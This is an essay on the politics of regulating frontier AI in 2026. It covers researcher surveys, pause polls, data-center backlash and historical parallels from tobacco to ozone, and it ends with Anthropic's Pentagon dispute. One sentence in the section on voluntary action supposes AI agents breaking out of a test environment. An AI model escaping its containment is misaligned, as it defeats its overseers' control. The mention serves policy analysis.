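Nearly 40% of the AI researchers surveyed by the publication Cybernews from October 1 to 9, 2026, want the most advanced systems developed more slowly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 103 people took part, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, the margin of error would be more than nine percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%.

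More of the researchers were worried than wanted a slowdown. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger but older survey, which found less concern about AI. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4,260 usable responses represent 4.3% of those invited. Of these respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures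 were 57% and 28%.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

The question doesn't quite support that conclusion. A researcher who saw a 5% chance of human extinction might still name misinformation because it is already happening. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned and under control, which overlaps with existential risk. Respondents also answered two years before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Since 77% of them worked at universities or research organisations, the survey provides little evidence about the views of staff at frontier companies.

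Neither survey asked about a specific law. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer, though it concerns AI that might have feelings or other experiences of its own. It surveyed roughly 250 researchers and 370 members of the public on whether governments should regulate such systems now. On a scale from −2 to 2, the researchers averaged −0.09, which is almost neutral, and the public averaged 0.81. The researchers disagreed with a ban (−0.91) and disagreed even more with never regulating (−1.17), but they wanted developers to adopt safeguards now (0.79). If researchers feel the same way about frontier AI, which is far from certain, they would be less likely than the public to demand new laws.

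Earlier surveys found broad support for caution in general terms. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine learning researchers said AI safety should get higher priority. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing human-level AI. In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the experts were more optimistic about the technology, but both groups wanted more regulation.

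*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the best-known survey of the field. In October 2023, it asked 2,778 researchers to forecast the pace and effects of AI progress, including the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide the researchers' uncertainty. Forecasts are also a poor guide to support for rules, because two people who both put the risk at 5% can disagree about whether a pause would reduce it.

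### Why a letter is not a survey

The July 2026 employee letter has a different weakness. It collected only agreement, so it doesn't show what the people who didn't sign think. If 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, as Trask's tally suggests, support in those companies could in principle be anywhere from 4% to nearly 100%.

Trask's headcounts include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the share of technical staff who signed was probably higher. For example, it would be 8% if technical staff made up half of the workforce and accounted for all the signatures. An exact figure would require separate counts of technical staff among signatories and employees.

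O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is better evidence of opinion than the letter, although each drew responses from about 4% of the people it could have reached. The survey team picked its invitees at random and respondents could give any answer, whereas the people who circulated the letter wanted signatures. An employee might also have signed the letter because a boss had, and Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, had by far the highest share of signatories. The low response rate is still a serious problem for the survey, because researchers with strong views may have been more willing to respond.

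Even the signatories gave few details of what they wanted. When 1,171 people had signed, *Pacing the Frontier* carried 76 personal comments. Some went well beyond the letter. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that avoiding catastrophe would take "much, much better coordination". Legislators would learn far more from an anonymous survey of all staff, with questions about required testing, a waiting period and a pause.

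### How much of the public wants a pause

Three American polls in September 2026 found 68%, 48% and 30% support for pausing AI development. Most of the difference probably comes from the choices they offered.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, described the Sanders and Casar proposal to more than 1,300 likely voters. Politico's poll, run by the London firm Public First (not the American campaign network of the same name), had 2,064 adults choose between pausing and continuing, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). El Balad's *استطلاع* gives the results of a Quinnipiac University poll that also offered a slowdown as an option.

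| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico | Pause to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac | Pause until safety can be assessed, slow down for the same purpose, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |

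When people can choose a slowdown, many prefer it to a pause. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted either a slowdown or a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in a survey of 2,051 adults that month, most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. A slowdown is closer to what Amodei asks for than to what Sanders asks for. But respondents who said "slow down" weren't choosing between a 14-day wait and a 90-day one, and they had probably never heard of either.

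The public has firmer views on who should decide. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), reports that mandatory safety and security standards won every pairing that included them. In the same survey, 86% supported a guaranteed off switch, but only 16% would let federal law override state AI laws. Advocacy groups choose questions that suit them, though Quinnipiac's results point the same way.

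Support for limits comes from both parties but is stronger among Democrats. The Sanders and Casar proposal was supported by 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans.

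Many voters want both AI safety and a lead over China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should come before staying ahead, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, based on a February poll of 1,741 registered voters, found that respondents chose rules even when the question mentioned that the United States might lose its lead, a risk that opponents of regulation often raise.

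Politico's poll found similar views in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026), and in every country more people wanted to pause than to continue.

The dates suggest that most of this support came before the companies' requests in 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to AI in December 2025, before Amodei's essays and the employee letter. The companies' requests can't have created that majority, but they may have made the issue more prominent or made specific proposals seem respectable.

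The Fox News poll also found that voters split almost evenly over whether the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI. Another 11% chose the president, and about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. By September 2026, CBS News found that people wanted companies and government to share the job. Disagreement over who should oversee AI makes a federal law harder to write, because people who agree that someone should act can still disagree about a bill that gives the power to a particular agency.

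### Data centers, jobs and runaway AI

In an NBC News exit poll of the November 2026 midterms, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The 56% total has since become a popular argument for AI legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

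It is harder to say what the mandate is for. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the question as covering both "AI and data centers", so a voter with a rising electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction would give the same answer. Voters can also call an issue a major factor without ranking it first. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centers mattered to over half of voters but were not the most crucial issue. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, they ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

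The best evidence on motives comes from an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 65% opposed having a data center in their community. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Much of this opposition would presumably remain even if frontier AI were perfectly safe.

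The worries overlap. In the CBS exit poll, people who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed a local data center. In the network's September survey, people who expected job losses tended to be pessimistic about AI in general. These correlations don't show which worry comes first, and a general dislike of technology companies could produce all of these worries.

The worries lead to different bills, though. A town can ban data centers, and Congress can pay for retraining, without placing any duty on a company that trains a dangerous model. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, so a politician who dealt only with jobs could claim to have answered public concern.

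People also distinguish between misuse of AI and loss of control over it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but it quotes the computer scientist Brian O'Neill saying that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Required testing could address both dangers, but a limit on recursive self-improvement mainly addresses loss of control, so it has less support from the wider concern about misuse.

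Voters may not need to share the industry's fears to support its proposals. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested arguments for six policies, including government testing, incident reports, a kill switch and stronger export controls on chips. Respondents supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The messages cited warnings but failed to make a plausible case for that worry. A campaign for required testing could therefore avoid mentioning extinction, but this would be harder in a campaign to ban superintelligence, because a ban makes little sense unless superintelligence is dangerous.

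Wide support often has little effect on law when people rank an issue low. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that in such cases elites and institutions mostly determine policy, and that without mass mobilisation the technology lobby would probably get its way. The midterms suggest that voters no longer rank AI so low, at least when the issue is data centres and their water use. Companies and their lobbyists probably still have more influence than voters over the details of model testing.

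### When a warning costs the speaker something

A request for regulation should be more convincing when it comes from someone who would lose by it. Imagine a voter who sees a 20% chance that AI needs strict rules. She believes that a chief executive would ask for them with a probability of 80% if they were needed, and only 10% if they weren't, because rules are expensive. When the executive does ask, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives her a new estimate of

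(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%.

A campaigner's request raises her estimate much less. If she thinks there is a 95% chance he would ask when rules were needed and an 80% chance he would ask when they weren't, her estimate rises to 23%.

The executive's advantage disappears if the voter suspects regulatory capture. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance he would ask for the rules even if they were unnecessary, because they would hurt his competitors. His request then raises her estimate to only 25%. So accusing Anthropic of wanting to lock in its lead, even falsely, can make the company's support for a bill nearly worthless as evidence.

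Benegal and Scruggs (2018) tested a political version of this idea in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, a survey experiment that corrected false beliefs about the scientific consensus and varied the party of the source. Republicans who spoke against their party's interest were the most persuasive. They persuaded listeners more than scientists did, whatever the listener's own politics, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that such statements work because they are rare and can be risky for the speaker, as with Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who called for action on climate change and lost his primary in 2010.

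This supports the idea that AI insiders can change minds, but only loosely. A Republican politician belongs to the same party as many of the sceptics, while few voters feel any loyalty to the head of an AI company. The experiment also concerned beliefs about what scientists think, and someone can accept that scientists agree about a danger and still oppose a law to deal with it. There is also less agreement to report on AI, as the surveys of researchers show. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) found, as its title indicates, that such messages have limited effects even on beliefs.

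Few experiments seem to have tested whether it matters who delivers a warning about AI. *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) is a dataset from one that did, an online experiment with 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. Zhang varied whether an AI risk was visible and which of six sources described it, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Each of the 12 combinations had about 53 people, enough to detect only fairly large differences. Zhang measured the credibility of the information, fear of AI and trust, none of which closely reflects support for a law. The setting also differs from the United States, where voters can punish legislators and have heard company heads accuse one another of bad faith.

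Other evidence suggests that AI insiders start with less credibility than climate scientists. Americans rated AI scientists 2.97 for trustworthiness and climate scientists 3.62, according to ScienceBlog. On whether the scientists shared respondents' values, the ratings were 2.67 and 3.31. But opinions of AI scientists were less politicized, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's description of the study. One party might therefore be less likely to reject a warning about AI automatically, at least until the parties settle into opposing positions.

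According to Dima's account of the Politico poll, the public considers researchers' warnings genuine. This removes one obstacle to persuasion, but people can believe a researcher is sincere and still wrong. No experiment has yet shown that support from Anthropic or OpenAI makes voters more likely to back a particular AI bill, so claims that it does rest on analogy.

### Voluntary action can weaken demand for law

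Better evidence exists for an effect in the opposite direction. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked whether companies can prevent strict laws by restraining themselves a little. Their experiments tested how voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to do more than the law requires.

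Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Malhotra, writing for Stanford's business school (2019), explains that firms may use such programmes to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that costly regulation is unnecessary.

It isn't surprising that a reassuring promise can weaken voters' support for a law. The results for activists and officials are more worrying, because these people know more about regulation and are the ones who push for laws or write them. But weaker demand for a law isn't always bad. If a voluntary programme fixes most of the problem, a strict law may no longer be worth the burden it imposes. The danger is that a modest programme reduces demand for a law just as much while leaving most of the problem in place.

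Applied to AI, the findings suggest that Anthropic's 14-day wait should do little to reduce demand for a law, because no other company has adopted it. The common limits that OpenAI wants developers to agree on would reduce demand more, since they are meant to cover the whole frontier. This is a problem for anyone who wants binding rules, because competition gives developers good reason to seek an agreement that includes everyone, and such an agreement is also the most likely to persuade legislators that they don't need to act.

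The voluntary safety measures that about twenty technology executives agreed on with Trump in September fit this description fairly well. El Balad notes that the Quinnipiac poll came out after that agreement, and 86% of respondents still wanted to make companies meet independent standards. The accord didn't end public demand for rules, but it may have reduced it. The poll can't rule this out because it had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the accord, and many respondents probably didn't know about it.

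AI may also differ from the environmental cases. Three-quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so a promise from them may reassure fewer people. When a developer promises to be careful and its AI agents then break out of a test environment, the promise could even increase demand for a law.

Anthropic also differs from the companies in the study because it both restrains itself and asks for a law, whereas Malhotra and colleagues tested only the effect of voluntary programmes. A company that says its own measures are inadequate might cancel out the reassurance they give. Researchers could test this cheaply by telling one group of officials about the 14-day wait, a second about the wait and Amodei's request for a legally required one, and a third about neither, then asking all three whether they would vote for a 60-day rule.

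## How earlier technology disputes compare

An experiment can show how a promise changes what voters or officials say they want, but not how Congress treats an industry over a decade. Past disputes give some idea of that. The government wanted limits on cigarettes and encryption, and industry resisted. Scientists working on atomic energy and recombinant DNA asked for restraint in their own fields. DuPont asked for rules on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and social media companies also asked for regulation. Five questions help compare these cases: who knew about the risks, who asked for limits, what the industry stood to lose or gain, what the government wanted, and whether binding rules followed and how soon.

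### Tobacco: denial, then a deal

Doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer in print by 1939, and a landmark article confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up a research committee after their public relations adviser convinced them that funding science would spread doubt better than avoiding it. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired since a 1953 meeting at a New York hotel. They publicly denied harms they had recognised internally decades earlier, and denied that nicotine was addictive though they knew it was, CNNMoney (2006) reported.

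Tobacco industry insiders denied the danger of smoking, so outsiders had to prove it. The US Surgeon General's report did so in 1964, and a year later Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that this law favoured the industry. It also stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising, and the warnings gave companies a defence when sick smokers sued. A second compromise, in 1970, took cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters then no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which had been influencing people more than the advertisements did.

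The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck down its rule in 2000 because Congress had not given it the power. Philip Morris, which had opposed the rule, supported a new law the following year. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* explains that existing drug law required products to be safe, and since cigarettes can't be, the FDA might have had to ban them. A law written specifically for cigarettes would remove that risk and make regulation more predictable.

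Philip Morris had about half of the US market. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which had about 38% between them, opposed the bill, though they accepted regulation in principle. They seem to have feared that tight advertising limits would lock in Philip Morris's lead. The bill banned most flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, which made up more than a quarter of a $70 billion market. Many people saw the exemption as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. The bill also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero. But the industry lost on another key demand, because the bill let the agency order changes that might make cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers.

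Congress passed the bill on June 12, 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report and eight years after Philip Morris asked for a law. When President Obama signed it and described it as a step in the fight against tobacco companies, a spokesman for Philip Morris's parent company pointed out that the company had supported the bill, according to The Washington Times (2009). That support had not been enough on its own. The Senate passed a similar bill in 2004 and the House passed one in 2008, but neither became law. The 2009 bill had the strong backing of a new president.

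Industry support isn't always necessary either. Congress banned smoking on short flights in 1988 and on longer ones the next year, despite the tobacco industry's vehement opposition. Glantz and colleagues think health groups could also have won more in 2009. The groups had negotiated the main terms years earlier, when Republicans looked likely to dominate government, and did not reopen them after the 2008 election. Any bill written to satisfy a powerful company carries this risk, because the concessions can remain after the political conditions that made them necessary have changed.

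### Encryption: government asks and loses

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US police and intelligence agencies feared that criminals and terrorists would use it to hide their communications. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, a government-designed chip that would encrypt telephone calls. Federal agencies would store a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had a court order, an arrangement called key escrow.

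*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how technical experts, privacy groups and companies united against the Clipper chip. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the chip, which ended the project. The government then proposed letting private parties hold the keys, and used export controls to pressure companies. In October 1996 it offered to let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys instead of 40-bit ones for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. A 56-bit system has about 65,000 times as many possible keys as a 40-bit one.

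Some companies were willing to compromise. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and that membership grew to more than fifty. But in September 1999 the government announced that it would remove nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products. The new rules took effect in January 2000, while bills to relax the controls were still stuck in committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Earlier bills to promote key escrow had failed. The only binding limits were existing export controls, which the executive branch could lift without Congress.

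Jarvis and Martin asked 55 people for interviews about why key escrow failed, and roughly a dozen agreed. They conclude that the decisive argument was the industry's warning that foreign customers would not buy American products if the US government could get the keys. Stewart Baker, formerly the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at this claim. He thought privacy groups might have lost on their own, but that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". Richard George, another former NSA official, gave more weight to court rulings that treated computer code as protected speech. These accounts are a dozen people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier, so they can't settle which argument was decisive.

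The technical experts mattered partly because they largely agreed. In 1997 a group that included inventors of modern cryptography wrote that key escrow would make systems less secure and much more expensive. Jim Dempsey, a privacy advocate at the time, said this stopped the government from asking people to trust its expertise. AI researchers are much more divided over whether a slowdown would help, so legislators can find experts who support either side.

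### Atomic scientists: one law and one failed plan

In July 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, petitioned President Truman. They argued that an attack on Japan could not be justified unless the United States first published its peace terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender. The petition did not prevent the bombing. The scientists then turned to who would control atomic energy after the war.

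That October, Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, drafted by people working with the War Department. Under some conditions, it would have let military officers fill the top posts in a new atomic commission. Anyone who shared atomic information could have faced a fine of up to $100,000 or five years in prison. The bill's House sponsor allowed one day of hearings. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and others went to Washington, set up a federation with a small office and one secretary, and won the support of women's groups, farmers and trade unions. They got a second day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

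Senator Brien McMahon's replacement bill put five civilians in charge, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. This was the fastest law in any of the six cases. But the government had wanted a law from the beginning, and the scientists succeeded in changing its provisions.

They didn't get everything they wanted. McMahon's first draft reflected their views, according to the President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but the Senate later gave the military a formal liaison committee. The final Act also kept strict secrecy, with penalties up to death for passing on secrets with intent to harm the United States. The physicist Wendell Furry called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

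Many of the scientists also wanted international control. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations authority would control dangerous atomic activities. The plan included automatic punishment for violators, which went well beyond what the government's advisers had recommended. The United States would destroy its bombs once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet Union would therefore have had to accept inspection while the United States still had the only bombs. It would also have lost its veto over punishments.

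The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted on the plan on December 31, 1946, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons. A treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons followed only in 1968, when five countries already had them. The first broad international limit took more than twenty years, compared with one year for domestic control of atomic energy.

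### Recombinant DNA: restraint without a statute

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind of experiment would have given bacteria antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. Nobody had been hurt, but the scientists feared that a modified organism might escape and spread disease.

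Researchers seem to have kept to the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. Universities that broke the guidelines could lose their grants. Privately funded companies were not legally bound by them, although the few in the field generally said they would comply.

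This gap was one reason that members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research. Many scientists, including some who had called for the moratorium, lobbied against legislation. They thought a commission would be slow and political, and new experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than they had feared. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. Kennedy dropped his bill, no other passed, and the government began to relax the guidelines within a few years.

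Scientists may support restraint only when they write the rules themselves. They may also have responded sensibly to better evidence, an explanation supported by the absence of any known disaster since then. Either way, their early request for caution did not commit them to supporting a law. The same could easily happen with the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, most of whom have never said which statute they would accept.

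The biologists also had an easier task. They lost some publications by waiting a few months, but no customers, because their field had almost no industry yet. They could stop dangerous experiments and continue the rest of their work, whereas AI researchers' employers depend on the very training runs that worry the researchers.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful. Meanwhile it disputed the evidence and opposed regulation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the industry organised against further limits. DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1981,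 when a new administration made regulation seem less likely.

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont called for international limits on CFCs, and a year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused senators' request to stop production. Within weeks, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over populated areas, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production.

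Business interests easily explain DuPont's position. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It knew of substitutes, but they would cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes and bind DuPont's European competitors too. However, the company asked for limits before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which is evidence against a purely cynical reading.

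The Reagan administration was divided over whether a treaty was necessary. The interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead, but Reagan eventually sided with the officials who wanted strong limits. DuPont's change of position probably made this easier, because opponents could no longer argue that the whole industry thought a treaty unworkable. But the discovery of the ozone hole, the substitutes and DuPont's change of position all came within a few years, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

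### Social media: years of asking

In March 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *The Washington Post* that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. The company was already under heavy pressure from Europe's strict privacy law and a scandal that had broken a year earlier over political consultants' use of its data. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research showing that Facebook knew more than it had told the public about Instagram's effects on some teenagers.

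By the end of 2025, more than six years after Zuckerberg's article, Congress had not passed a general privacy law or any other broad law of the kind he had described. A House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it did not become law. The Senate voted 91 to 3 in 2024 for a bill to make platforms safer for children, but the House never voted on it. Congress did pass narrower laws. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business or face a ban, and a 2025 law gave platforms 48 hours after a complaint to remove intimate images published without consent.

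Almost everyone agreed there should be rules, but legislators disagreed over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals could sue. Zuckerberg's general support did not help settle either dispute. When his company backed specific proposals, it favoured laws requiring app stores to check users' ages, a duty that would fall mainly on Apple and Google.

Amodei's November essay is more useful to legislators in this respect. It takes a position on state laws and lawsuits, and the waiting period would apply to his own company.

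### What the six cases can and cannot show

| Case | Who knew the risks | Who asked for limits | Industry's stake | What government wanted | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Companies, who denied them; outside doctors | Health groups; Philip Morris from 2001 | Its main product | Divided for decades; in favour by 2009 | Weak law 1 year after the 1964 report, strong one after 45 |
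| Encryption | Security agencies; experts, who saw dangers in escrow | Government | Foreign sales | Access to keys | Old export limits, mostly lifted by 2000; no new law |
| Atomic energy | Scientists and the military | Scientists | No commercial industry yet | A law, at first with a large military role | US law in 1 year; Baruch Plan failed |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers | Researchers, then legislators | Freedom to experiment; little business yet | Divided | Funding conditions in 2 years; no statute |
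| Ozone | Outside chemists | Scientists; DuPont from 1986 | Small share of sales, with substitutes to sell | Divided, then in favour | Treaty 13 years after the warning and 1 year after DuPont's request |
| Social media | Companies, partly in private; outside researchers | Campaigners; Facebook from 2019 | Its main product | Rules, but no agreement on which | Narrow laws after 5 and 6 years |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Developers and outside researchers | Some developers, staff, researchers and legislators | Its main product, with no substitute | President opposed; others divided | Some state laws; none from Congress |

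Leading companies asked for rules in three of the cases, and a substantial rule followed in two, tobacco and ozone. This is very weak evidence that asking helps. Even if company support made no difference and each dispute had a 50% chance of ending in a substantial rule, at least two out of three would do so half the time.

These cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. Historians write about the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and an industry that asked for a rule and got no answer from Congress would have left much less of a record. The length of a delay also depends on where one starts counting. The tobacco law came 45 years after the Surgeon General's report but only eight after Philip Morris endorsed the idea. Six cases that differ in so many ways are too few to separate the effect of industry support from that of a disaster, a new president or a cheap substitute.

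Whenever these disputes led to a substantial new rule, as in 1946, 1987 and 2009, the White House wanted the rule by the end. Philip Morris and DuPont removed an obstacle, but neither had to persuade a president who was firmly opposed.

### Are the roles reversed?

Some observers think that AI has reversed the usual roles of industry and government. Alberto compares the "fearful industry" and "fearless governments" of September 2026 to the atomic scientist Robert Oppenheimer facing President Truman, but Oppenheimer and Truman were less opposed than the comparison suggests. Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill within months and offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and Oppenheimer at first saw no pressing problem with the bill. The government also already owned the bomb, while AI companies own the models they want the government to regulate.

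The stronger claim is that AI developers are asking for limits on their main product while the president refuses them, and that they are doing so before the product has caused large-scale harm and with no substitute to sell. Most parts of this have some precedent. Philip Morris and Facebook asked for rules on their main products, but only after great damage or scandal. The biologists acted before any harm, but they had nothing to sell. DuPont had a substitute to sell and plenty of other business. None of the six cases combines these features, and in none did a president resist limits that the leading companies wanted.

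Even so, the phrase "limits on its main product" slightly overstates the sacrifice a developer would make. Under Amodei's waiting period, Anthropic could keep selling the models it has already released, so it would give up some future growth but keep its present revenue. The tobacco law made a similar allowance, exempting products on sale by February 2007 from advance approval.

Only part of the AI industry wants limits, and AI companies and investors paid for both sides of the 2026 campaign. This split looks much like the tobacco industry's in 2009, when the market leader and its rivals took opposite sides, except that AI companies disagree even about whether there should be limits.

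Government is split as well. Some members of Congress want strict rules, three states already have disclosure laws, and even Trump's administration used export controls against an Anthropic model in June. The administration is evidently willing to restrict AI companies in cases it chooses. Each side therefore includes both companies and politicians. Unusually, two of the leading developers disagree with the White House about general rules.

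In the tobacco and ozone cases, a large company's consent weakened the main opposition to a rule. If the main obstacle to AI regulation is the president, Anthropic's consent would weaken the opposition much less.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's conflict with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, might seem the clearest example of reversed roles. Anthropic's contract terms forbade using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. Negotiations broke down in February 2026.

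Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and possibly much more business with those contractors. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

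Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply risk was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had punished the company for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin found the government had contradicted itself. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force the company to provide its technology. The government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

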